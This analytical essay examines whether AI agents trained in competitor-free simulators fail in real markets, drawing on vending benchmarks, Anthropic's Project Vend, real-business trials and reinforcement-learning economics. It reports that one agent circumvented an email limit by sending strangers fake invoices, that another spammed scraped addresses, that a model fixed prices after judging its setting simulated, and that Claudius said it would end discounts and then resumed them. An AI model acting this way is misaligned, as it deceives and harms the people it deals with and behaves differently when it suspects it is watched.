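Tests with several independent sellers are still unusual. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which models run vending machines over long periods, lists similar benchmarks. Merchant-Bench and StoreBench each cover one online store, Business Arena one cross-border shop, and RetailBench one supermarket. E-Commerce Bench covers up to four online stores, but they share a warehouse.

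CEO-Bench, another business simulation, represents competition through scripted rises in what customers expect rather than through simulated competitors, so a product that satisfied customers early on gradually stops being good enough. This is more demanding than a static market, and a firm that never improves will lose customers, as it would in reality. But expectations rise the same way whatever the firm does. For the shop in the previous section, this would be like a slow fall in demand, which the agent could learn about from its sales, as it learns about winter.

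Scripted rivals put every model under the same pressure, so scores from different months are comparable, unlike Arena scores. Models also can't form a cartel with a script. Scripted rivals are good for testing whether a model keeps up with a changing market, but not whether its strategy would survive an opponent who studies it.

Market-Bench, by contrast, has 20 models compete. Having many sellers can partly deter collusion, a job Arena leaves to a regulator. If three sellers in the shop example formed a perfect cartel, they would share $225 a day and get $75 each, and a seller who undercut the others could roughly triple its income. With 20 sellers, each member's share is $11.25, and undercutting pays almost 20 times as much for as long as the others fail to respond. An agreement among 20 sellers is also harder to reach and to police. Even if the sellers compete on quantity, which lowers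 prices less than competing on price does, the equilibrium price falls from $1.75 with three sellers to about $1.14 with 20, against a cost of $1.00. These figures come from the shop example, not Market-Bench, but they show why three or four machines at one location are a poor guide to a crowded market.

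## AI agents running real businesses

A shop with real customers faces competition even if nobody designs it in, because customers can buy elsewhere or not buy at all. In early 2025, Andon Labs opened such a shop with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. The store was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked on Slack with its customers, who were almost all Anthropic employees. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesalers.

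Anthropic had not specifically trained Claude to run a shop, so the project can't show how a strategy learned in a simulator without competitors performs in the real world. It does show how real customers behave differently from simulated ones.

### A $3 drink beside a free one

Claudius sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a fridge where employees could get the same drink for free. After a customer pointed this out, Claudius kept selling Coke Zero at $3.00.

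Vending-Bench has no equivalent of the free fridge. In the soda example from the previous section, a price of $3.00 still earned $5 a day. That price would probably earn close to nothing next to a fridge offering the same drink for free. No price cut would have helped, so Claudius should have stocked something the fridge didn't have.

Claudius failed to deal with a competitor here, but this is weak evidence that the lack of competitors in a simulator caused the failure, because Claudius ignored the missing fact even after the customer supplied it. The failure probably also cost little, since it involved only a few unsold cans. Anthropic traces the steepest fall in the shop's value to a purchase of metal cubes.

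### Customers who bargain

An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others followed. Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without looking up what they would cost, and sold them at a loss. It also gave discount codes to people who asked on Slack, and let many others use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube.

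Claudius was offering Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount when one of them said that employees made up 99 percent of its customers. A discount of that size eliminates the profit on any item marked up by a third or less, such as one that costs $3 and sells for $4. Claudius replied that the employee had made an excellent point and announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

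Claudius also missed easy profits. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

A shop with no competitors would also lose money in all of these ways. The invented account and the neglected Irn-Bru order are errors. The discounts are more relevant here because they involve customers responding to the shop, which the original Vending-Bench left out. It simulates customers with a formula, so they can't ask for a discount or tell a colleague that asking works. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to such requests. This habit does no harm in a simulator where customers can't make them.

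### The second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), a follow-up with the same title as the first report, reports that the shop did much better with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and Claudius expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London.

Several things changed along with the model. Claudius could now see what it had paid for its stock, browse the web for prices and suppliers, and collect payment before ordering. It also had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. This rule was one of the most effective changes, and it generally led to higher prices and longer delivery estimates. Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled, and Seymour Cash approved requests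 for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money despite Seymour Cash's management.

These changes mostly concern costs and customers, and they would probably have helped less if competition had caused most of the early losses. However, some of the improvement may have come from avoiding competition. A third agent, Clothius, designed T-shirts, hats and other merchandise to order, and many of its products made a decent profit. Employees can't get a stress ball with the company's logo from the free fridge, and having a single one made elsewhere would take some trouble. Anthropic credits the clear division of work between Clothius and Claudius, which is also plausible.

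The customers had also changed. Anthropic says its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have raised profits even if the agent had learned nothing. To test the setups from both phases with new people, Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try them in their newsroom. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the newsroom's shop started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Of everything in the project, this trial came closest to keeping the agent the same and changing the people around it. However, the reporters were trying to break the shop, so they tested it more harshly than most shops' customers would.

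One trick in the second phase did depend on an outside market. Some employees tried to buy gold bars from Claudius below the market price, which would have let them resell the gold at a profit. Suppose a small bar costs $100 everywhere, including to the agent, and the agent quotes $95 half the time and $105 the other half, so its quotes are right on average. Under Vending-Bench's demand formula, with the elasticity from the soda example, it would sell nearly as many bars at $105 as at $95, and the errors would almost cancel out. Real customers who know the market price would buy only at $95, and the agent would lose $5 on every sale. Pricing errors that cost an agent almost nothing in the simulator can therefore lose it money once its customers can trade elsewhere.

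By the summer of 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson had told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better than the agent running the shop in Anthropic's office. His company built the shop, so he is not a neutral judge. An office shop also faces little competition. Its customers work a few steps away, and apart from what their employer provides for free, the alternatives require a walk or a wait for delivery. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven such shops, all in the offices of AI companies or related firms. Their results are a poor guide to how the same agents would do on a street with other shops.

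### A store on a shopping street

Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique, on such a street in April 2026. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) describes how the store is run by Luna, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna chose the stock (books, candles, games, art prints), commissioned the interior and hired two people. It didn't tell them up front that their only boss would be an AI, and it failed to schedule anyone for opening day, though it got one of them to come in at the last minute. Again, a shop can make these mistakes without any competitors.

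Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the store's rent is $7,500 a month on a three-year lease and that the agent has a budget of $100,000. The rent comes to almost $250 a day, so if the goods cost half of what Luna charges for them, the store has to sell nearly $500 worth a day to cover the rent, before paying wages. People who want a candle or a book also have plenty of other places to buy one. The founders, who opened the store to find out what agents get wrong, told reporters that they didn't expect it to be lucrative.

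Competition accounts for part of that rent, because other businesses want premises in the same district. The simulated vending machine's location costs $2 a day, or $730 a year, and the best model makes about $15,000 a year there. A real landlord who learned of those profits would raise the rent or look for another tenant. Even in Arena, each model keeps whatever its location turns out to be worth.

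Some of Andon Market's visitors presumably come to see a shop run by an AI, and they would have less reason to come if competitors opened AI-run shops too. Its sales in the first months will therefore be higher than those of a shop with the same manager but without the novelty.

### Fifteen businesses in about three days

In December 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think up their own businesses and try to make as much profit as they can in the real world. The test gives them no shop, office or captive customers. Each company's models ran five businesses, and all fifteen lost money.

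| Company whose models ran the businesses | Total sales | Average loss (dollars) | Smallest loss (dollars) | Largest loss (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11 | 203 | 95 (Tacky & Bright) | 503 (Same Day Funeral Programs) |
| OpenAI | 0 | 89 | 18 (Exhibit Volume) | 254 (Gathered Portrait) |
| Google | 1 | 256 | 130 (Pine & Crew) | 311 (DayRun Print) |

The conditions are less certain than the results. SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries, gives a duration of 77 hours and starting capital of $1,000, and lists Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra among the models. These details need confirmation, because the summaries contain at least two mistakes. According to one summary, only Claude brought in revenue, but Andon Labs lists a sale for ClearLoad, one of Google's businesses. The other gives $256 as the most that a model lost, but that is Google's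 average loss, and Same Day Funeral Programs lost about twice that.

The size of the loss is a poor measure of business skill, because a model that did nothing would have lost nothing and come first. OpenAI's models had the smallest average loss but sold nothing, and SnipVote attributes GPT-6.2 Astra's small losses to not advertising. Anthropic's models made 11 of the 12 sales but lost more than twice as much on average. After three days, it is hard to tell whether a business is wasting money or has paid for customers who haven't arrived yet.

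SnipVote also reports that Anthropic's businesses had $698 in revenue. If that is right, they spent about $1,711 in total, since they lost $1,013. On average, each sale then brought in about $63 and cost about $156, including setup costs. An established competitor has an advantage even if it never reacts to the newcomer, because it has already paid its setup costs and some of its customers come back every year.

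The results of one business, Santa Picked Up, show how hard it is to infer the effect of competition from these figures. Judging by its name, it sold phone calls from Santa Claus. Planet Money's *AI is coming for Santa's job* (2026) describes that market as crowded. An Iowa firm has sold calls with human Santas since 2004, and its founder now sees many rivals offering cheaper calls with AI Santas. Santa Picked Up made four sales, tied for the most of any business in the test, though it should have been among the worst sellers if competition were the main thing holding these businesses back. A crowded market can be a sign of demand, and many parents want Santa calls in December. Some of them may still have chosen a cheaper rival, but four sales and a loss of $177 aren't enough to tell how many.

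### Seven agents and eleven visitors

A smaller trial provides better information about where agents lost potential customers. Bottleneck Labs designed the experiment itself, reported it in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), and published the agents' full records with the report. Each of seven agents got $300, a computer, a bank account, an email address and a way to take payments, and had 72 hours to make as much money as it could. Together they spent about $360 of their capital, and running the models cost the company about $2,800 more. Their only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself.

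The seven businesses had 11 genuine visitors in total. Even if one visitor in twenty had been willing to buy, which would be a good rate for an unknown website, there would still be a 57 percent chance of no sales. Hardly anyone got far enough to compare the agents' prices or products with a rival's, so the lack of revenue is almost no evidence of whether they could compete.

Most of the agents were asleep most of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours without a break. Others tried to reach customers by email. An agent running xAI's Grok 4.5 took 373 addresses from a forum thread for job seekers and offered to rewrite their résumés. One running Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to audit people's software. When its email service limited its messages, it sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they had never ordered. It reasoned that the payment company would email the invoices,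 which got around the limit.

Soon recipients wrote back demanding that the agents stop, one job seeker started a public thread about the spam, and an email provider temporarily blocked an account. Bottleneck Labs then halted both agents and cancelled the invoices. These responses came from people the agents had bothered and services they had used, not from rival businesses. An agent that learned to find customers in a simulator where unwanted email had no consequences would probably learn to send a lot of it, and would fail in the real world even without competitors.

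### From simulated profit to real losses

These results may not be directly comparable with the vending scores. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into $15,515 in the simulator, while real businesses run by OpenAI's models lost an average of $89. If competition caused this difference, its effect would be very large.

Most of the gap disappears when the periods match. A profit of $15,015 over a year is about $41 a day, or $132 in 77 hours, so the gap is closer to $220 than to $15,000. Even $220 is probably too high, because a simulated machine's first three days are unlikely to be average. The model has to find a wholesaler, pay for stock and wait for it to arrive. Since Andon Labs scores only the bank balance, a model that went on to make $15,000 could easily be down a few hundred dollars on the third day. The companies may also have entered newer models in the December test than those on the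 vending leaderboard.

The difference in tasks matters more than the difference in dates. Vending-Bench gives the model a machine where people already pass by and buy things, which the demand formula represents as a base level of sales, *B*. A new website has a *B* of almost zero, and most of the work is raising it. Vending-Bench doesn't test that work, so even an accurate vending machine simulator with competitors would not predict how well a model does it.

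Competition can still contribute to the losses in two ways, which the first section separates. Established sellers take customers simply by being there, as the free fridge did. They can also react to a newcomer by cutting prices or copying its product. But the 15 businesses made only 12 sales between them in three days, so competitors had almost nothing to react to. An established printer of funeral programs would hardly change its prices over two lost orders. Online advertising may be an exception, because advertisers often bid against one another automatically, and a newcomer's bid can raise the price at once. Otherwise, competitors had no time to respond as they do in the undercutting example, so their reactions can't explain much of the losses.

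That leaves established sellers, the difficulty of getting noticed, and the models' own mistakes as possible explanations. Counting visitors would help to separate them. A site with a thousand visitors and no sales probably has the wrong product or price, and its visitors may well have bought from a rival, while a site with ten visitors has no sales because too few people know it exists. Giving a group of people the same money and the same three days would also help. Many of them would lose money too, and only the models' losses beyond theirs would need an explanation specific to AI.

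### When a model suspects a simulation

All of these comparisons assume that a model behaves the same way in a simulator as it does with real money, which may not be true. A model that believes its customers and money are imaginary has less reason to treat the customers well or be careful with the money. Profit could therefore be lower in the real world because the model behaves differently there, even if the simulator represented the competitors perfectly.

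Some evidence suggests that models can pick up on such cues. In Arena, Claude Opus 4.8 once reasoned that the simulation allowed price-fixing and went ahead with it, which suggests that a model's beliefs about whether its setting is real can affect its decisions. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge AI ethicist quoted by Futurism, thinks that models now have a pretty good grasp of their situation, which they lacked a few years ago. This evidence doesn't show whether such beliefs raise or lower profits, or by how much. A model that thinks the money is real might avoid a bad purchase, or it might avoid the advertising that a new business needs.

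An agent running a real business can also doubt that it is real, so these trials don't settle whether agents misbehave because they think they are being tested. Claudius's email tool couldn't send real email, its wholesalers were Andon Labs' staff, and it discovered that some of the "emails" it received were coming through Slack. The agents in the Bottleneck Labs trial had real bank accounts and still billed strangers for work that nobody had ordered. They may have thought the whole trial was a test, or they may have known that the strangers were real and billed them anyway.

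A cleaner experiment would change only what the model believes about the shop. Andon Labs could give the same model two sets of Vending-Bench runs, one with a statement that the business is simulated and one with convincing signs that it is real. The customers, suppliers and demand formula would be identical in both sets, and neither would include a competitor, so any consistent difference in the final balance would have to come from the model's beliefs.

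## Simulated firms that learn to use market power

Real businesses lose money for so many reasons that it is hard to isolate the effect of a missing competitor. In some simpler economic models, one can calculate what firms do in competitive equilibrium and compare it with what an agent learns. *From Individual Learning to Market Equilibrium* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) makes this comparison for a simulated labour market. An agent that trained as the only firm learned to keep wages down by hiring less.

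### A labour market with one employer

Chen and Zhang use a search-and-matching model, economists' standard explanation of why unemployed workers and unfilled jobs exist at the same time. Firms pay to post vacancies and unemployed workers look for jobs, but it takes time for firms and workers to find each other. The market's tightness, θ, is the number of vacancies per unemployed worker. When θ is high, workers find jobs quickly and firms wait longer to fill vacancies.

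If a firm has $l_t$ workers and posts $v_t$ vacancies, its workforce in the next quarter is

$$l_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,l_t + q(\theta_t)\,v_t$$

where λ is the share of jobs that end each quarter (1.44 percent) and q(θ) is the probability of filling a vacancy. The firm's profit is $f(l) - wl - cv$: its output, minus wages, minus a cost c for each vacancy. Output grows with the workforce, but each extra worker adds less than the one before. Firms and workers bargain over the wage w, and workers get more in a tight market because they could easily find another job.

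In competitive equilibrium there are many firms, each too small to affect the market's tightness. Each one hires until

$$f'(l) - w(l) - w'(l)\,l = \frac{(r+\lambda)\,c}{q(\theta)}$$

The left side is the profit one more worker adds per quarter, which is the extra output minus that worker's wage and minus any change in what the firm pays its other workers. The right side is the cost of filling the job, spread over time. It is higher when vacancies fill slowly, jobs end often, or the interest rate r is high.

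Chen and Zhang chose the parameters to fit Japanese data, including a tightness of 0.78, or 78 vacancies for every 100 unemployed workers. They set the vacancy cost so that the model's equilibrium would have this tightness. A simulation that reaches 0.78 has therefore solved the model without predicting anything about Japan.

They then trained a single firm by reinforcement learning. The firm observed the employment and unemployment rates and chose how many vacancies to post, and the simulator calculated tightness from that firm's vacancies alone. Over five runs, tightness settled at around 0.1, about an eighth of its equilibrium value, and the firm earned much more than the equilibrium profit of 0.168 per quarter. It had become a monopsonist, a sole buyer that lowers the price it pays by buying less, much as the shop in the first section raised its price by selling less. In *On the Fragility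 of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a language model that was the only seller in a simulated market also used its market power. It settled within 1 percent of the monopoly price, although it didn't know the demand curve.

The labour simulator's formula for the probability of filling a vacancy looks wrong, because it gives about 1.9 at a tightness of 0.1. If the probability is capped at 1, the lone firm's long-run profit under the model's equations is highest at a tightness of about 0.11, so the agent had found nearly the best policy for its simulator.

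The table below uses the same limit to estimate what this policy would do elsewhere. The first column gives Chen and Zhang's equilibrium. The other two columns come from putting the learned tightness into Chen and Zhang's equations. In the last column, the firm moves to a market where many other firms hold tightness at 0.78 and keeps posting as many vacancies as before.

| | Competitive equilibrium | The firm alone | The same vacancies among many firms |
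|---|---|---|---|
| Market tightness | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Firm's workforce | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Wage | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Profit per quarter | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

When the firm operates among competitors, only about half of its vacancies fill each quarter, so it shrinks to about half the size of its rivals. It also pays a higher wage, because each worker in a smaller firm adds more to output and can bargain for higher pay. Its profit is half of what it earned alone, but only about 12 percent below what its rivals earn. Most of the lost profit was unavailable under any policy in a competitive market.

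### Structural and parametric bias

Chen and Zhang attribute the firm's behaviour to two errors. The structural bias is the firm's control over tightness. In the long run, the lone firm does best when

$$f' - w - w'l = \frac{c + \dfrac{\partial \theta}{\partial v}\, l\, \dfrac{\partial w}{\partial \theta}}{\dfrac{q}{\lambda} + \dfrac{v}{\lambda}\,\dfrac{\partial q}{\partial \theta}\,\dfrac{\partial \theta}{\partial v}}$$

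The numerator is the cost of posting one more vacancy every quarter. Besides c, it includes the higher wage that all *l* workers get when the extra vacancy tightens the market. The denominator is the number of workers the extra vacancy eventually adds, which is less than q/λ because a tighter market makes every vacancy harder to fill. Both effects make hiring more expensive for the lone firm, so it posts fewer vacancies. A small firm can't change tightness, so its ∂θ/∂v is zero and the right side becomes λc/q.

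That expression differs from the competitive condition, which has r + λ where this has λ. Chen and Zhang call the difference a parametric bias. They argue that the learning firm ignores the interest it could have earned on the money it spends on vacancies, and so underestimates their cost by a factor of

$$\chi = \frac{(r+\lambda)\,c/q(\theta)}{\lambda\, c/q(\theta)} = 1 + \frac{r}{\lambda}$$

With a quarterly interest rate of 1 percent, χ is about 1.69. Their remedy is to charge the firm an effective cost of $c_{\text{eff}} = (1 + r/\lambda)\,c$, which raises the cost of a vacancy from 0.268 to about 0.454.

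The case for this second correction is weak. The agent already discounts future profits by 1 percent per quarter, and a small firm that discounts at this rate will reach (r + λ)c/q without any adjustment. The expression λc/q comes from comparing steady states, which leaves out the delay between paying for a vacancy and profiting from the worker. Raising the cost as well would count the interest twice.

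Even if the parametric bias were real, it would be small. According to the model's equations, dropping r from the competitive condition would raise tightness only from 0.78 to about 0.80, so nearly all of the deviation comes from the missing competitors.

Chen and Zhang's experiments nevertheless seem to support making both corrections. Tightness came out too high when they corrected only the structure, and stayed far below equilibrium when they corrected only the cost. The algebra does not explain the excess hiring in the structure-only runs. That excess may come from another feature of the training, and solving the small firm's problem with ordinary numerical methods, without a learning agent, would help settle this.

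### Training against the average of all firms

To correct the structural bias, Chen and Zhang use a mean-field method, in which the agent responds to the average effect of everyone's behaviour instead of to individual competitors. It works as follows:

1. Guess the market's tightness.
2. Train the firm with tightness fixed at that value, so that its vacancies change its own workforce but not the market.
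3. Simulate a population of firms that all follow the learned policy, and calculate the tightness they produce together.
4. Use the result as the next guess, and repeat until the guess and the result agree.

Suppose the guess for market tightness is 0.1. Wages are then low and vacancies fill quickly, so the firm learns to hire a lot. If every firm does this, the market tightens and wages rise, so 0.1 can't be the answer. If the guess is 0.78, the firms' best policy produces that same tightness. With both corrections in place, Chen and Zhang's simulation settled around this value.

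Chen and Zhang prove that the procedure converges if a change in the guessed tightness always leads to a smaller change in the resulting tightness. Their parameters appear to violate this condition. If the guess is 0.79 and firms respond to it exactly, each wants about 1.5 percent fewer workers than at 0.78. Unemployment then rises from 3.3 to about 4.7 percent and tightness falls to about 0.53, so an error of 0.01 in the guess produces an error of about 0.25 in the result. The procedure can still work if the policy changes only slightly in each round. They partly attribute the stability they observed to their algorithm's gradual updates, but with a faster-learning agent the guesses may swing back and forth.

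In *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) get a similar effect without separate rounds. Prices in their simulated economies respond to what all households do, but the algorithm treats them as fixed when it calculates how to improve a household's policy, so the household never learns to manipulate them. Their method solves three standard economic models in about one to three minutes each.

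### Where the mean-field assumption fails

The method assumes many small, similar firms. In the shop example, three sellers who compete on quantity end up at $1.75 a bottle, and 100 would end up at $1.03. A mean-field calculation ignores each seller's influence on the price and gives $1.00 in both cases, which is nearly right for 100 sellers but far too low for three. An agent trained this way for a market with three large firms would learn to act as if it had no influence on the price, when it has a great deal.

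In more general games the error can shrink more slowly. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) describes the usual rate, at which the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of players, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many firms. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that a related approximation can be reasonably accurate with only a couple of firms under certain conditions. That approximation can still be far off in an industry where a few leading firms compete with many small ones.

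A market that starts with many small firms may become concentrated. *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub, 2010) shows that the conditions that make the mean-field approximation accurate also keep a market fragmented as the number of firms grows. Where those conditions fail, larger firms can gain more from growing further, and a few may come to dominate. Anyone who uses the approximation therefore has to check how the firms' policies would change the market's structure, as well as how many firms there are today.

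Real labour markets have some large employers. *Granular Search, Market Structure, and Wages* (Jarosch, Nimczik and Sorkin, 2024) models a market where a worker who leaves a large employer also loses access to its other vacancies, and so has less bargaining power. In a version fitted to Austrian data, this lowers wages by about 2.6 percent, or 1,500 euros a year per worker. The lone firm in Chen and Zhang's simulator lowers them by about 15 percent. The models differ too much to compare closely, but an agent trained alone probably learns to expect too much market power, and one trained by the mean-field method would learn to expect none.

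The obvious alternative is to put many learning agents in the simulator. In *ABIDES-Economist* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues, 2024), households, firms, the central bank and the government can all learn, which is meant to answer the Lucas critique. Chen and Zhang argue that simulating a large population this way is too slow and unstable to find precise equilibria. More recent work weakens the objection about speed. *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga, 2025) trained 529 simulated households in about two hours on an ordinary processor, and *JaxMARL-BC* (2026) is designed to cut the time for such models to seconds. Precision is harder to judge. With 20 identical households, Gabriele and colleagues reproduced the main patterns of a well-known mean-field model, but wealth was somewhat more equal than in the original (a Gini index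 of 0.18, against 0.25).

They also found a case where training one agent alone does no harm. A single household, choosing how much to work and consume, learned the textbook solution. If it saves more, it pushes interest rates down and wages up. Since it receives both the interest and the wages, its income always equals the economy's whole output, and it gains nothing by manipulating either price. The lone employer does gain by holding wages down, because those wages are somebody else's income.

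### Consumers who visit more sellers

A firm can have market power even with 99 competitors. *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues, 2024) kept the number of sellers the same and varied how many of them each consumer visited.

The simulated economy is an agent-based model that tracks individual households and firms instead of solving equations for the whole market. It has 1,000 workers, a bank, 20 machinery makers and 100 firms that sell consumer goods. In each period, every consumer visits a few randomly chosen sellers, buys from the cheapest, and moves on to the next cheapest with any money left over. Sellers normally follow a fixed rule. For example, a seller with unsold goods cuts its price if it charges at least the average price, and otherwise cuts production.

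Brusatin and colleagues replaced between one and 20 of the 100 sellers with learning firms. Each learning firm adjusted its price and output based on how its price compared with the average and how its output compared with demand. Its reward was its profit, with a penalty of 100 for going bankrupt. The researchers trained the firms in each configuration for 100 episodes of 5,000 periods and tested them for 20 episodes.

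When only one firm was learning and each consumer visited two sellers, the firm produced very little and charged very high prices. When consumers visited more sellers, it switched abruptly to producing a lot and pricing just below its competitors. The switch came at around three sellers per consumer, a number Brusatin and colleagues mention for both strategies.

A rough calculation shows how much a seller's market power depends on the number of sellers each worker visits. If each worker visits two, a seller gets about 20 visits per period, and the most expensive seller makes a sale only when the worker's other seller has run out of stock. If half of the sellers run out, that leaves it about ten customers. If each worker visits five sellers, it gets 50 visits, but all four cheaper sellers have to run out first, which leaves it about three customers. With ten sellers per worker, it has almost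 none. The seller has 99 competitors in every case, so the number of firms in a simulator is a poor measure of how competitive the simulated market is.

The undercutting strategy depended on rivals following a fixed rule. With five sellers per consumer, Brusatin and colleagues increased the number of learning firms, which all shared one policy. One or two learning firms still undercut the market, but three or more charged roughly the average price and produced moderate amounts, and their profits dropped sharply.

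Brusatin and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger competition, but three learning firms in a market of 100 rarely compete directly. Only about 8 percent of the consumers who visit one of them also visit another. The firms may affect each other through the average price, which the other 97 sellers follow. Sharing a policy also seems to matter, because three learning firms with separate policies all continued to undercut the market and earned much more than three that shared one. Training with a shared policy had therefore failed to find or keep a strategy that was still available.

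Firms with separate policies began to diverge when there were four of them, with some undercutting and others charging the average price. With 15 firms, a third group appeared that sold small amounts at high prices. On average, firms with separate policies always earned more than firms that shared one, even though they couldn't communicate. The section on pricing algorithms discusses whether learning sellers can also keep prices high together.

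The economy's total output rose with any number of learning firms, partly because those firms produced more. Undercutting made output less stable because it drove more of the rule-following firms into bankruptcy. When three or more learning firms shared a policy, output was more stable than in the original model.

This work has had few direct follow-ups. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers the study and its results. Gabriele and colleagues, who include one of the study's authors, continued to put learning agents into economic models. But those agents are households that trade in perfectly competitive markets, so the results don't test the threshold of three sellers.

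### Moving a policy to another market

In both the labour market and the consumer economy, researchers changed the competition and retrained the agents. Because they controlled the simulator, they could attribute the new policies to those changes. This is strong evidence that missing responses affect what an agent learns.

Retraining a firm does not show how its old policy would have done under the new conditions. Testing that would require taking a firm trained with two sellers per consumer and running it with five, without further training. The firm would probably lose most of its customers, but how much its profit fell would depend on how often cheaper sellers ran out of stock. Brusatin and colleagues have published their code, so this experiment would be easy to add.

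Even then, the result would only compare one simulator with another. Garrido-Merchán, Coronado-Vaca and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents for Strategic Production Policies in Microeconomic Market Simulations*, trained a producer against three scripted competitors and suggested that such policies could work in real markets. Their agents consistently earned more than fixed or random strategies. But the scripted competitors tend to produce less when the agent produces more, which rewards the agent for expanding. A real competitor might keep its output up and accept a lower price for a while. An agent trained only against competitors that cut their output has had no chance to learn how to respond.

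## Trading agents trained on recorded prices

The simulated economies in the previous section used made-up firms and customers. A stock market simulator can instead use the behaviour of real traders, because exchanges record the orders they receive. Most people who test a trading strategy start with a backtest, which tests the strategy on past data like this. The data contains the decisions of thousands of competitors, but those competitors decided without the agent in the market, and its actions can't change what they did.

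### The order book and market replay

Stock exchanges match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, a list of the buy and sell offers still waiting to be filled. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A market order trades immediately at the best price available. The highest waiting offer to buy is the best bid, the lowest waiting offer to sell is the best ask, and the mid-price is halfway between them.

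*How to Evaluate Trading Strategies?* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) shows an order book with a best bid of $585.33 and offers of 200 shares at $585.94, 200 at $585.98, 200 at $586.10 and 300 at $586.89. A market order for 600 shares uses up the first three offers, at an average price of about $586.01. This raises the best ask to $586.89 and the mid-price by almost half a dollar before anyone has reacted. Some sellers may then raise their prices because they suspect that the buyer knows something, while others may see a good moment to sell, which pushes the price back down. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) calls the immediate price change direct impact and the reactions indirect impact.

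Market replay is a simulator that plays back recorded prices and orders. In a simple version, it loads each recorded book in turn and lets the agent trade against it:

1. The agent buys the 200 shares on offer at $585.94.
2. The simulator loads the next recorded book. Nobody bought those 200 shares in the real market, so they are on offer again.
3. No seller raises a price and no other buyer joins in, because the record contains no reaction to the agent.
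4. The agent buys the same 200 shares again, as often as it likes.
5. Five minutes later, the record shows buyers bidding $586.54. The simulator lets the agent sell everything at that price, 60 cents above what it paid.

One purchase makes $120 and a hundred make $12,000. An agent that trains on this record will learn to buy as much as its cash allows.

Balch and colleagues built a more careful replay from an hour of real trading, with 86,615 recorded events. It keeps a working order book, so shares the agent buys are no longer on offer. But the recorded traders still place their original orders, which gradually restore the book. When they placed market orders for twice the number of shares available at the best price, the mid-price jumped and then drifted back toward its recorded path, faster after sales than after purchases. The replay includes most of the direct impact but none of the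 indirect impact.

Other faults in a backtest can inflate profits. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) lists several shortcuts that agents can learn, such as trading at a price that was unavailable in real time or benefiting from a reward scale fitted using future data. Profits from these shortcuts would disappear in live trading even if no other trader noticed the agent.

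### The square-root rule

Large investors usually split an order into many small pieces. Researchers call the whole a metaorder, and they have found a simple rule for how far it moves the price:

$$I(Q) = Y\,\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

Here *Q* is the size of the metaorder, *V* the stock's daily trading volume, σ its daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price change) and *Y* a constant often close to 1. An order four times as large moves the price twice as far.

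The best evidence for the square-root law comes from Japan. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They treated consecutive market orders in the same direction from one trader as a metaorder and estimated the exponent separately for each liquid stock. The 2,299 estimates averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. On artificial data with an exponent of exactly 0.5, the procedure gave the same average and almost as much spread. It therefore slightly underestimates the exponent, and the corrected average is 0.500. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), which uses the same data, adds that the impact doesn't depend on how long the metaorder takes, so a trader can't avoid it just by buying more slowly.

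These are averages over real orders, and traders often buy because they expect the price to rise, so part of the measured impact may be a rise that would have happened anyway. Sato and Kanazawa also found an average exponent close to 0.5 across 1,293 individual traders, who presumably differed in strategy and skill, so good forecasts probably don't explain the shape of the rule. Forecasts could still affect *Y*, which averaged 0.84 across stocks and 1.50 across traders.

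### The best size for an order

Suppose a stock has a daily volatility of 2 percent, *Y* is 1, and an agent correctly predicts that the price will rise by 0.10 percent. The price climbs as the agent buys, so its average cost is lower than the final impact. Under a square-root rule the average is two thirds of the final impact. If *q* is the order's share of daily volume, the profit as a share of the order's value is

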